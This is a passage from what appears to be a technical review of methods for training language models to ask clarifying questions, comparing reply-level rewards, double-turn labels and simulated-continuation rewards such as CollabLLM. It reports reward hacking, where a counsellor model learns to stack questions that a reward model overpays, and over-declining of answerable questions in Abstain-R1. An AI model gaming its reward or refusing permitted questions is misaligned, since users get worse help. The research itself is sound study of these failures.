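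On the code and mathematics tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. On the other four tasks, models usually tried to answer immediately, so the researchers couldn't make the comparison.

Some of that difference may come from how the simulation works. A conversation ended as soon as an answer was correct, so a correct first answer was always the final turn. It would therefore count as late in the conversation if the researchers counted only the turns that took place. Models may also have waited more often on problems they found easier.

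A second experiment gives better reason to think that a model's earlier attempts make its later answers worse. GPT-4o scored 59.1 on four of the tasks when the user gave the information gradually. Its score rose to 76.6 when a last message repeated all the information, but it scored 90.9 when it received the pieces together at the start. In the last two cases, the final message contained everything the model needed, but the lower score came after a history that included its own earlier replies.

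These simulated users kept supplying information whether or not the assistant asked for it, so a model that waited would have received every piece. The experiment therefore shows the harm in answering early more clearly than the benefit of asking. It also did not test whether reply-level scores caused the early answers.

Two later studies also report large drops over several turns. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Laban and colleagues had also tested, kept about 60% of their performance in the same kind of test. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, reports that GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first turn to 59.0 on the second. That fall could come from harder follow-up questions or from errors carried over from the first turn, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether GPT-5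 should have asked for more information.

### Short-sighted training without a judge

Even a perfectly accurate score can have a similar effect if it covers only one reply. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with known answers. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so the score didn't depend on a judge's preferences. They then told the model to try again whenever it was wrong, for up to five attempts in total. In about 70% of the problems it never solved, it gave the same wrong answer all five times.

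Publicly released models showed the same tendency. Liu and colleagues measured the share of attempts that produced a new answer in several of these models, before and after single-turn reinforcement learning. The share fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a 32B model and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5B model. The drop was smaller for other models and varied with the training algorithm.

The explanation is that this training concentrates probability on one answer. If a model gives answer y with probability q(y), two independent attempts match with probability

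Σ q(y)²,

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Training for a single correct attempt gives the model no reason to keep alternatives in reserve. For five independent attempts to match 70% of the time, one answer would need a probability of about 93%. The model had also seen that its earlier attempts were wrong, so it should have repeated itself less than independent attempts would.

Liu and colleagues added later turns to training, which raised success over several turns by up to 14% compared with single-turn training. After each wrong answer, the model received only a request to try again. A correct answer on a later attempt earned a smaller reward, and repeating an answer brought a penalty.

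This affects clarifying questions too, because a question is worth little if the model doesn't change its answer in response to the user. Mathematics problems test this only indirectly, but some evidence comes from conversation. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested what models do when a user queries a wrong answer to an answerable question. The GPT model repeated its mistake 72–73% of the time and the Claude model 57–59%. The comparison doesn't show which part of either model's training was responsible.

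### Reward models that overpay questions

Scoring one reply at a time can also make a model ask too many questions. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to act as a counsellor. They trained it for 200 steps on single-reply scores from a reward model, which had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists and predicted such preferences correctly about 78% of the time.

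To check whether the conversations improved, the researchers used MindEval, a benchmark in which the trained model talks to a simulated patient for ten turns and a language model rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6. The reward rose throughout training, but the MindEval rating peaked at 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 over the last 50 steps. Ratings of the same conversations by two other language models showed the same decline.

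A language model read samples of the replies during training and described habits that the reward model seemed to be encouraging. One of the most common was asking several questions in one reply, and another was offering the patient a set of options. In one conversation, a patient mentioned having ice cream with their wife after her dental appointment. The trained model asked what she had been like on their first date, and then whether the patient would rather talk about their family or something else.

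Longer conversations didn't solve the problem. In another experiment, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and was rewarded with the reward model's average score for them. The MindEval rating again rose and then fell, and the model again stacked questions and offered options. Averaging encourages a question at every turn if the judge scores questions too high, whereas it discouraged them in the earlier table because the judge scored them too low.

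Retraining the reward model didn't solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply had at least one of the bad habits and the preferred reply had none. Training against the new reward model produced mostly different habits, but stacked questions reappeared. Subtracting a penalty whenever a reply showed a known habit worked better, and the average rating over the last 50 steps was 3.84.

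The experiment doesn't show how much of the decline in ratings came from questions alone. The largest fall was for natural, unformulaic communication, which many other habits could also have damaged. By the end, for example, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". The instructions for finding bad habits also gave stacked questions as an example, so the language model was prompted to look for them. Most of the questions were therapeutic ones about the patient's life, which serve a different purpose from asking what a request means.

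Still, the result shows that reply-level judges don't always undervalue questions. General chat data seems to favour complete answers, while psychologists comparing counselling replies presumably favour some questions. A reward model can learn either preference from how replies look, without learning which questions would get useful information.

Rewards for declining to answer can go wrong in the same way. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained models to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the models did best on unanswerable ones, but their accuracy on answerable ones dropped sharply and they declined far too often. Adding the penalty restored much of the lost accuracy.

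### Telling the judge when to reward a question

The simplest remedy for a judge that misvalues questions is to tell it which ones deserve credit. A *rubric* does this with a list of written criteria. The best-developed example here is HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative number of points, and that a judge decides whether the reply meets it.

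One of HealthBench's seven themes is context-seeking, which covers noticing that key information is missing and asking for the most informative part of it. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that a language model generated most of the benchmark's conversations from physicians' specifications, and that physicians wrote criteria for each conversation. The benchmark has 48,562 different criteria. A subset of 3,671 examples uses 34 general criteria for critical behaviours, which several physicians validated.

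Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child and doesn't mention the child's weight. A rubric might give 6 points for asking the weight and deduct 8 for recommending a specific dose without knowing it. A reply that confidently gives a dose scores −8 and one that asks the weight scores 6, so the judge ranks them correctly without having to predict the rest of the conversation. These points are invented, but they show how a rubric can bring a reply-level score closer to the action value.

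The rubric's author has to do the forecasting instead. The author must know that the child's weight is missing and that it changes the dose, then decide whether the parent can reasonably supply it, whether a short table of doses by weight would be better than a question, and whether the situation is urgent enough that advice should come first. A physician can often settle these points for one written conversation. Settling them is much harder for a request such as "make this paragraph better", where the answer depends on what the particular user wants.

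Even experts may disagree on how to apply a rubric. Baldo and colleagues cite Jafari Meimandi and colleagues, who found that psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating models' replies with a shared, calibrated rubric.

Telling the judge to reward a question whenever the request is ambiguous would take less work than writing separate criteria for each conversation, but the judge would have to recognise ambiguity. Su and Cardie found that most models wrongly flagged many clear questions as ambiguous, especially without supporting passages. Suppose that 20% of requests are ambiguous, and that a judge flags 70% of those and half of the clear ones. About three-quarters of the flagged requests would then be clear, and the judge would reward needless questions in response to all of them.

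Giving the chat model general instructions leads to a similar problem. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions where appropriate, its rate of follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, about one and a half times the human supporters' rate. Its clarifying questions matched the humans' timing slightly less often than expected by chance.

A penalty for irrelevant questions helps only if it is the right size. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) notes that a uniform penalty would push models to make assumptions, so its scoring is more lenient early in a conversation, when more is unknown.

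A rubric also leaves later turns out of the score, even when its author has thought carefully about them. In the paracetamol example, a reply earns its 6 points for asking the child's weight, even if the assistant would recommend the same dose whatever the parent answered.

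## Labelling a question by the answer it leads to

Developers can do without a rubric by showing annotators the answer that a clarifying question leads to. A *double-turn preference* is a preference label that an annotator gives only after answering the clarifying question and reading the model's next reply. The annotator only has to check whether the final answer was the one they wanted. Zhang and colleagues proposed the method and tested it on short factual questions, using simulated users instead of annotators.

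### The football example

Suppose three people ask who the highest-paid football player is. Two mean soccer and one means American football. Zhang and colleagues compare four possible replies:

| Reply | What happens next | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| A: names Cristiano Ronaldo | The conversation ends | 2 |
| B: names Joe Burrow, an American football player | The conversation ends | 1 |
| C: asks which sport the user means | Each user says which, and the model names the right player | 3 |
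| D: asks which time period the user means | Everyone says "currently", and the model names Ronaldo | 2 |

If the three people judge the replies straight away, each votes for the answer that fits their own reading. A wins by two votes to one, and the questions, C and D, get no votes. If they judge after the exchange, C wins because it satisfies everyone. D ranks below A because it satisfies the same two people but takes an extra turn. Judging after the exchange therefore gives a question credit only if asking it leads to answers that satisfy more people.

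### From candidate replies to labels

In the experiments, the procedure for each query was as follows:

1. One model writes six clarifying questions, and another writes a direct answer.
2. The researchers create one simulated user for each distinct answer that human annotators gave to the query. Each user has one of those answers in mind.
3. For each clarifying question, a trained user simulator writes each user's response.
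4. A separate answering model reads the exchange and gives that user a final answer.
5. Each candidate's score is the share of users whose final answer exactly matches the one they had in mind. The direct answer is the same for everyone, so it can match only one of the distinct answers.
6. The researchers turn the scores into preference pairs. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.
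7. They train the model on these pairs with DPO.

The score in step 5 estimates the action value but leaves out the user's time. The tie rule partly makes up for this because, with three simulated users, a question has to satisfy at least one more of them than the direct answer does, a lead of 0.33. Deducting 0.1 for each question, as in the earlier worked example, would give the same labels as the tie rule for any query with fewer than ten simulated users.

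A bigger problem is that each distinct answer gets one simulated user, however common that reading is. If 95% of people mean one thing and 5% another, a direct answer to the common reading would suit nearly everyone but satisfy only one of the two simulated users. This affects only about 10% of the training queries, those with several distinct answers. The rest have a single simulated user, and a question beats the direct answer only if it leads to the right answer and the direct answer was wrong.

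### Results on factual questions

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma. They first taught the models to imitate clarifying questions written by GPT-4, then applied DPO with different labels. The test set was 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, 1,172 of them ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 accepted answers each. GPT-4 simulated the users in the test, so the models faced a different simulator from the one used to produce their training labels.

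The measure was F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that were correct with the share of accepted answers the model found. If the model asked a question, each answer also had to be right for the user who received it. The table gives F1 out of 100.

| Training | Model replies per conversation | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
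| Imitating clarifying questions | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then DPO, single-turn reward model | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Then DPO, double-turn labels | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Choosing whether to ask, double-turn labels | about 1.6 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Models trained on double-turn labels scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than models trained on labels from an off-the-shelf single-turn reward model. That reward model had been trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, but for Llama 3, training on its labels gave slightly worse results than no preference training.

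This is good evidence that such a reward model struggles to tell useful questions from useless ones. It doesn't show that the model prefers direct answers over clarifying questions, because the model only ranked questions against one another. The double-turn labels also drew on the annotated answers, which the reward model wasn't given. Some of their advantage may therefore come from access to the answers rather than from looking ahead. A judge given the accepted answers but not the rest of the conversation would help separate the two effects, but the experiments didn't include one.

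Asking also helped on questions that annotators considered unambiguous. On these, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it had double-turn training and asked first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover the right answer even when nothing is ambiguous.

Their examples suggest that some of this gain comes from the simulated user hinting at the answer. When asked who won the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize, the direct-answer model named only Kailash Satyarthi. The question-asking model asked which individual or organization had won, which merely repeats the query. The simulated user replied "the individuals who won", and the model then named both Satyarthi and Malala Yousafzai. The plural revealed that there was more than one winner, a hint that a real user who didn't know the answer couldn't have given. The researchers discarded test replies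 that contained the expected answer itself, but that filter can't catch hints like this.

### Choosing whether to ask

The models in the last row of the table could either ask or answer. They have lower F1 than the models that always ask, but F1 includes no penalty for the extra turn, so it favours asking every time.

We can check whether this explains the result by subtracting c points for each question. For Llama 2, always asking then scores 32.8 − c, choosing scores 24.3 − 0.56c, and never asking scores 21.1. Choosing beats always asking only if c is above about 19, and it beats never asking only if c is below about 6. No value of c makes choosing the best of the three, and the same is true for Llama 3 and Gemma.

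The main problem seems to be that a model trained to do both jobs does them less well than two specialised models. Its choices about when to ask don't help much either. When Zhang and colleagues had Llama 2 ask equally often but at random, its F1 fell only from 24.3 to 23.4.

They also measured how often the models made the correct choice. A decision to answer directly was correct if the question was unambiguous and the model's answer was right. On this measure the three models scored between 59% and 64%, 4 to 7 points better than choosing at random. The models' choices agreed with the human labels of ambiguity only about 54% of the time, against 51–52% for random choices.

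Agreement with human labels may be the wrong target, though. A separate classifier trained to decide when Llama 2 should ask agreed with those labels 59% of the time, yet F1 was 0.4 points lower, at 23.9. Zhang and colleagues think this is because their model avoids questions whose answers it couldn't use, but such a small difference is weak support for that explanation.

### Scoring open-ended answers

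Exact match works only if the right answer is a few words long. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had already scored questions for open-ended requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. GPT-4 read a fictional user's profile and wrote an ideal response for that person. Mistral 7B, which couldn't see the profile, asked up to three questions of another model playing the user. The researchers generated ten conversations for each combination of user and request and kept the one with the highest value of

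log p(ideal response | request, conversation),

where p is the probability under the original Mistral. They trained the original model on the questions in those conversations, together with final responses that Mistral itself had written, and then repeated the whole process with the improved model.

After two rounds, the trained model's final responses beat the original model's on 72% of tasks, with GPT-4 as the judge. The win rates were 65% and 62% when two other models simulated the user.

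Most of the gain disappeared when the original Mistral wrote the final response. Given the trained model's questions and the user's replies, it won 57% of comparisons after two rounds and 50% after three. The trained model had evidently learned to use the replies as well as to ask for them. A version trained only on the questions lost the ability to answer, so the model needed training on both asking and answering. Another version, trained on GPT-4's ideal responses, made up details about users, probably because those responses relied on facts from the profile that weren't in the conversation.

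*STaR-GATE* can't teach a model when to answer directly, since every candidate conversation contains at least one question. Its score also rose over the rounds when the replies came from a different user, though to a much lower level, so some of the increase was unrelated to the person being helped. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar likelihood score for their factual questions and got an F1 of 27.2 for Llama 2, 35.9 for Llama 3 and 31.5 for Gemma. Scoring by exact match did better for all three, though only slightly for Llama 3.

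### Rejecting questions that end badly

*STaR-GATE* learns only from its best conversations. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses the bad ones, in a method called action-based contrastive self-training (ACT). ACT starts from existing conversations, labelled at each point with whether the assistant should ask or answer. In the initial preference pairs, the preferred reply comes from the dataset, and the rejected one is a Gemini reply of the opposite kind.

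During training, the model writes its own reply at each of these points. If it answers where it should have asked, or the reverse, its reply becomes the rejected one. If it makes the right choice, a user simulator and the model continue the conversation until the model answers. If the final answer is good, the model's attempt becomes the new preferred example. If it is bad, the attempt becomes the rejected example, so a question can lose because of the answer that follows it.

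Chen and colleagues tested this on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial reports. In one example, a user asked for a company's total liabilities without giving a year. A model trained only by imitation gave the 2019 figure. The ACT model asked which year, was told 2018, and gave the right figure.

With 50 training conversations, ACT's answers after a clarifying question scored 57.2, against 43.5 for imitation alone. Without the simulated continuations, ACT scored 50.1. The model's choices between asking and answering scored almost the same with the simulations (82.2) as without them (81.4), so the simulations mainly taught the model to make better use of what the user told it.

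When ACT builds its pairs, it takes the decision about when to ask from the dataset. If the dataset has an answer at a given turn, ACT rejects a question there without checking where the question would have led. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treat these labels as objective and that such datasets are often noisy.

### Rewarding a changed answer

A question about an image can be clear but lack the context needed to answer it. For example, telling whether a photo was taken in the first or second half of the year may require knowing where it was taken. In *Clarify or Answer*, Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) trained one model to decide whether to ask a clarifying question and another to write it. A third model, which they did not train, gave the final answer.

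A question's reward rises by 0.5 if the user's reply changes the final answer and falls by 0.3 if it doesn't. This partly follows the logic of value of information, but the change doesn't have to be an improvement, so a reply that turns a right answer into a wrong one also adds 0.5. The rest of the reward covers the question's format, relevance, novelty and similarity to a human-written question. Whether the answer changes accounts for only about a fifth of the range between the lowest and highest possible rewards.

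On Cao and colleagues' own test set, questions from their 7B model scored 0.81 out of 1 for changing the answer. Even when the researchers supplied perfect decisions about when to ask, only 45% of the final answers were correct. On another dataset, perfect decisions raised accuracy by 7 to 11 points, but the best model got only 42% right. Cao and colleagues conclude that the decision to ask isn't the main bottleneck. Some errors may also come from GPT-4o, which simulated the user and made up plausible replies from the image without being told the missing context.

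### When a good question gets a bad answer

In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) measured the two skills separately, again on PACIFIC. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to imitate the dataset's conversations. Before training, both models almost always answered directly. The table shows how they responded after training.

| | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous turns where the model asked | 68% | 71% |
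| Correct final answers after asking on those turns | 28% | 18% |
| Correct answers on clear turns, when answering directly | 38% | 36% |

On ambiguous turns, Llama 3 asked a clarifying question and then answered correctly 19% of the time. If it always asked but its answers were no more accurate, this would rise to 28%. If it asked no more often but always answered correctly afterward, it would rise to 68%. Su and Healey therefore argue that the main bottleneck is answering after clarification.

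The figures don't show that the models misunderstood the user's reply, because bad questions also lowered the score after asking. If the model asked about the wrong thing, the simulated user replied "irrelevant". Su and Healey acknowledge that models can fail this way. The models also got fewer than four in ten *clear* questions right, so much of the difficulty probably comes from reading financial tables and doing the arithmetic. The experiment covers one dataset and two small models that were old by 2026, and stronger models may well have less trouble with the final answer.

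Still, the finding exposes a weakness in double-turn labels, which mark a question down whenever the final answer is wrong. Suppose a request has two readings, with one simulated user for each, and the assistant answers correctly 28% of the time once it knows the reading. A good question then satisfies 28% of users on average, while a direct answer satisfies 14%. If the answers succeed or fail independently, the question scores higher in only 37% of comparisons. The direct answer scores higher in 15%, and the other 49% are ties, which are also labelled in favour of the direct answer. Most labels would therefore favour the direct answer, even though asking satisfies twice as many users on average. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, the question would score higher in 83% of comparisons.

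This is close to the conditions in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where F1 stayed below 40 even after useful questions. In the 28% example, three-quarters of the ties are cases where both replies fail everyone. Developers could discard those ties and keep the tie rule for cases where both replies succeed. The question would then win 59% of the remaining comparisons.

Even after ties are discarded, a question may score low because the answering model is weak, not because the question is bad. The low score is right for a model that can't use the user's reply, but it becomes outdated once the model gets better at answering. A model that has already learned not to ask, though, gets little practice at using replies. A stronger answering model would give cleaner labels, but they would reward questions whose replies the trained model can't yet use. Zhang and colleagues saw a mild form of this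 mismatch when they merged their question-asking and answering models into one, which lowered F1 by 1.9 to 4.1 points.

Other researchers have changed how much a question's reward depends on the final answer. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) gives the bonus for good clarification only if the final answer is correct. *When and What to Ask* (2026) instead checks each question against a list of missing facts. A question that covers at least one of them earns 0.8, one that covers none loses 0.8, and answering too early loses 2. The final answer is scored separately at the last turn, so a good question keeps its reward even if the answer is wrong. However, someone has to list the missing facts in advance.

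*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) avoids the list by measuring how much the user's reply helps. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and again with the reply removed, and the question earns

log(p(correct answer | with the reply) / p(correct answer | without the reply)).

If the reply raises that probability from 5% to 30%, the question earns about 1.8, even though the model would still usually answer wrongly. If the reply raises it from 90% to 95%, the question earns only 0.05. However, a simulated user who gives away that the prize had two winners would also raise the probability, and the question would be rewarded for the hint.

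## Rewards computed from simulated continuations

Double-turn labels are based on one further exchange after a clarifying question. CollabLLM, a training method from Wu and colleagues, applies to any kind of reply and takes more of the later conversation into account. It gives each reply a *multiturn-aware reward*, the average conversation-level score over several simulated continuations.

### The reward and its parts

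Let h be the conversation so far, m a candidate reply, g the simulated user's hidden goal and f a continuation. The multiturn-aware reward is

MR(h, m | g) = E[R(h, m, f | g)],

where R scores the whole conversation and E averages over the continuations that might follow m. This is the action value of m for a user with goal g.

The conversation-level score R adds up the three parts introduced earlier:

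R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity.

*Task success* compares the final product with a reference solution. BLEU scores documents by counting the short word sequences they share with a target article. Code succeeds if it passes its tests, and a language model checks the final answers to mathematics problems.

The middle term is a deduction for length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Wu and colleagues set λ at 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and mathematics, so the deduction reaches its maximum of 1 at 10,000 tokens for a document and 2,000 for the other tasks. *Interactivity* is a language model's rating of the assistant, from 0 to 1.

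The cap keeps the deduction for long conversations from outweighing the other two parts, but text past 2,000 tokens adds no further deduction. In the mathematics test, the untrained model's replies averaged 3,400 tokens per conversation.

### From continuations to training data

The procedure for building the training data was as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It receives the hidden goal, such as an article to reproduce, and writes a request. Its instructions tell it to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and end the chat once it is satisfied.
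2. The assistant, GPT-4o at this stage, writes several candidate replies.
3. After each candidate, the simulated user and the assistant continue for up to w further turns. A turn is one user message and one reply. Wu and colleagues used w = 2 and ran three continuations per candidate.
4. The three conversation-level scores are averaged to give the candidate's reward.
5. The candidate with the highest reward becomes the preferred reply and a lower-ranked one becomes the rejected reply. The preferred reply and the simulated user's response to it join the conversation, and the process repeats at the next turn.

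Wu and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the top-ranked replies in this data and another to learn from the preference pairs through DPO. They then trained both versions further online, where the model being trained takes part in the simulations. They used PPO for the imitation version and more DPO for the other.

A later implementation, nano-verl's *Recipe*, uses GRPO instead and lets developers weight each part of the score separately. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) nevertheless classifies CollabLLM as training on fixed conversation logs rather than on the model's own live conversations with a simulator.

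The data came from 500 conversations for each of the three tasks, 7,457 turns in all. Preferred replies had an average reward of 0.31 for documents, compared with 0.25 for rejected ones. The averages were 0.49 and 0.21 for code, and 0.86 and 0.55 for mathematics.

Simulation multiplies the text that models have to generate. Two further turns add four messages, so three continuations add 12 messages for every candidate. With two candidates at each of the 7,457 turns, that makes about 179,000 messages and 45,000 continuations to score, if none of the conversations ends early. Using real people instead of simulated users would be far more expensive. In their user study, Wu and colleagues paid $10 for a conversation of at least eight turns, or up to $2.50 for two turns. At $2.50 each, 45,000 continuations would cost about $112,000. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM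 Interaction* (2026) learns a reward for each turn instead of sampling continuations.

CollabLLM compares replies for one hidden goal at a time, so its preference pairs can have the same fault as the annotators' votes in the earlier 60/40 example. Even with perfect simulations, 60% of the pairs would favour the direct answer, although asking is better on average.

DPO could still teach the model not to ask clarifying questions, because it uses only the order within each pair. PPO would favour asking, because it uses the size of each reward. For their double-turn labels, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each reply across several simulated users before forming a pair. The risk is smaller for open-ended requests, such as writing an article, because a guess rarely fits any user's goal exactly.

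### The tokenizer example

Wu and colleagues illustrate the reward with a request for a Python function that tokenizes a text file (splits the text into words). The user names the function and the software library but doesn't say which tokenizer to use or whether to clean up the text first.

The untrained model wrote code immediately. Its function converted the text to lower case and removed punctuation and common words such as "the", none of which the user had requested. The simulated user later corrected these assumptions, but the final code was still wrong. The CollabLLM model first asked about the tokenizer, error handling and package installation, and its final code passed every test.

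The researchers then scored the two opening replies in several ways:

| Score | Turns after the reply | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, rated by a language model | 0 | The code |
| Task success alone | 0 | Neither, as both score zero |
| Task success, length and interactivity | 0 | The question, slightly |
| Multiturn-aware reward | 1 to 3 | The question, most clearly with 2 or 3 turns |

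Task success can't distinguish the two replies, because the presumptuous reply's code is wrong and the clarifying question contains no code. Replacing the helpfulness judge with a perfect test of the code would therefore remove the bias towards the presumptuous reply, but would still give the model no reason to ask.

The helpfulness judge's prompt included a description of the user's intent, so a lack of information about what the user wanted doesn't fully explain its mistake. The prompt also included a criterion for whether the reply gave enough information to help the user, and a question that only collects information does badly on that criterion. Telling a judge the user's goal may therefore not be enough if it still scores every reply on whether it delivers part of the solution.

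### How far to look ahead

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of looking ahead by training models for document editing with w set at 1, 2 and 3. They compared these with models trained on the three scores in the table that exclude later turns. Looking ahead gave better documents, less text to read and higher interactivity ratings. Even models trained on the score that combined task success, length and interactivity did worse when it covered only the immediate reply, so the look-ahead itself seems to have helped.

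Wider windows generally improved results too, but training required more computation. With three continuations per candidate, w = 1 requires 6 extra messages, w = 2 requires 12 and w = 3 requires 18. Wu and colleagues chose w = 2 to balance the gains against the added computation.

With w = 1, a question gets credit for the answer that comes straight after the user's response, as in a double-turn label. That can be too short. In the tokenizer example, the reward favoured the question more clearly with two or three further turns, which gave the assistant time to get the details and write precise code.

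A two-turn window can also be too short. The training conversations averaged about five turns, so a window that starts near the beginning usually stops before the end, and the score measures how good the work is at that point. A tutor's hint that helps the student four turns later would get no credit for that help and would score lower than a full solution.

### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues compared their models with the untrained Llama and with the same Llama prompted to ask clarifying and follow-up questions. The table shows the results for the online DPO version, with all values out of 100.

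| Task and measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code: pass rate | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Code: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics: accuracy | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Mathematics: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

The headline figures are average relative gains of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity over the best baselines. In absolute terms, task performance rose by 1.8 points for documents, 2.0 for code and 4.0 for mathematics, and the trained model still failed most of the code and mathematics problems. It also wrote less than the prompted model, by 8% for documents, 13% for code and 18% for mathematics.

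The improvement is probably real but small. In mathematics, the gain amounts to 33 correct answers out of 200 instead of 25, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The results across tasks are stronger evidence, because all four trained versions beat the prompted model on all three measures of task success. The PPO version reached 38.5 for documents and 14.0 for code.

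The researchers tested the code-trained version of the model on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories, to see whether it had learned when to ask a clarifying question. In one story, a child visits a zoo with their grandparents, goes home and hears a bedtime story. The question "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child.

| | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers directly when it is clear |
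|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Untrained Llama | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

After training on code, the model asked for clarification about three times as often when a question about a story was ambiguous. It also asked on 27.7% of clear questions, up from 9.6%. It still got better at telling the two apart, as the gap between its rates of asking grew from about 7 percentage points to 25.

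Whether this is an improvement depends on how common ambiguity is. Wu and colleagues report that average accuracy rose from 53.3% to 62.6%, with ambiguous and clear questions weighted equally. If 10% of questions were ambiguous, the trained model would make the right choice 70% of the time and the untrained one 83%. The trained model is right more often only when more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous. These figures also treat asking a needless clarifying question as no worse than failing to ask a needed one.

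### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People who used it spent 10.4% less time than those with the untrained model and 15.6% less than those with the prompted one.

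Participants gave documents written with CollabLLM an average quality rating of 8.50 out of 10. They put 56.9% of these documents in the top band, compared with 39.3% of those written with the untrained model. The shares who rated their documents at least good were much closer, at 91.4% and 88.5%. The percentages fit groups of about 60 people, and with groups that small, a gap as large as the one in the top band would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The gap in engagement is somewhat stronger evidence, with 63.8% of participants calling CollabLLM highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the untrained model.

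The comments fit the theory fairly well. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another said that CollabLLM's questions raised things they had never thought of. But one person said CollabLLM asked for information they had already provided, and a user of the prompted model complained of getting the same questions "over and over".

The study is much better evidence than a simulated user's rating, though its design favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants answered preparatory questions about their topic before the chat and were told not to paste in all their answers at once. They also had to complete at least eight exchanges, so they couldn't stop early if the first draft was good. The participants rated their own documents, and the study doesn't show whether other readers would have preferred them.

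### Credit for asking, whatever follows

The interactivity rating could reward questions even when they don't lead to a better result. The rubric published by Wu and colleagues gives an assistant the top mark of 3 if it is very engaging and "asks all relevant questions", and a 1 if it asks few relevant questions. The rubric excludes correctness from the interactivity mark.

Suppose interactivity marks of 1, 2 and 3 become scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. If one extra question raises a coding conversation's mark from 2 to 3, the interactivity score rises by 0.5. If the question and the user's response add 100 tokens, the deduction for length grows by 0.05. The assistant therefore gains 0.45 even if it ignores the response. The question would reduce the expected reward only if it lowered the chance of passing the tests by more than 45 percentage points.

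This happens on a small scale in the tokenizer example. With no later turns, both replies scored zero for task success, but the question still scored slightly higher overall because of its length and interactivity. Its much larger lead with two or three further turns is better evidence of real benefit, since those turns gave the assistant time to produce the right code.

Ties in task success make the other two parts more important. Suppose each continuation of a coding conversation has a 12% chance of passing the tests, which is close to the trained models' results. If the continuations succeed or fail independently, all six for a pair of candidates fail 46% of the time. Length and interactivity then decide which reply the model learns to prefer.

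The next table gives a rough estimate of how much each part contributed, using the published formula and the average changes in test results between the prompted model and the online DPO version.

| Task | Task success | Less text | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | +0.018 | +0.018 | +0.300 |
| Code | +0.020 | +0.100 | +0.183 |
| Mathematics | +0.040 | 0 | +0.140 |

Interactivity accounts for most of the increase in every task. In mathematics, writing less doesn't raise the reward because both models are past the cap. This calculation is approximate because training scored shorter stretches of conversation and may have used a different judge. For documents, interactivity probably contributed less in practice. The preferred replies in that training set had an average reward of 0.31, whereas the same calculation gives the prompted model 0.75.

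The large gains in interactivity are also weaker evidence than they appear. Training probably used the published rubric, in which case the test measured the same quality the model had been rewarded for. A direct check would be to train a model on simulated continuations without the interactivity term. Wu and colleagues didn't include such a model in their comparisons, so we can't tell from them how many of the extra questions were useful. Two studies from 2026 used rewards without an interactivity term.

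### Rewarding less uncertainty

*Ask to Be Sure* (Bai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that recommend films. The researchers argue that a reply can seem interactive without revealing much about the user's taste, so their reward measures how much the user's response narrows down what the assistant would recommend.

At a given point in the conversation, the assistant writes a list of five films, and does so five times. If p(x) is the share of places on those lists that film x takes, with higher places counting more, the uncertainty is the entropy

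H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

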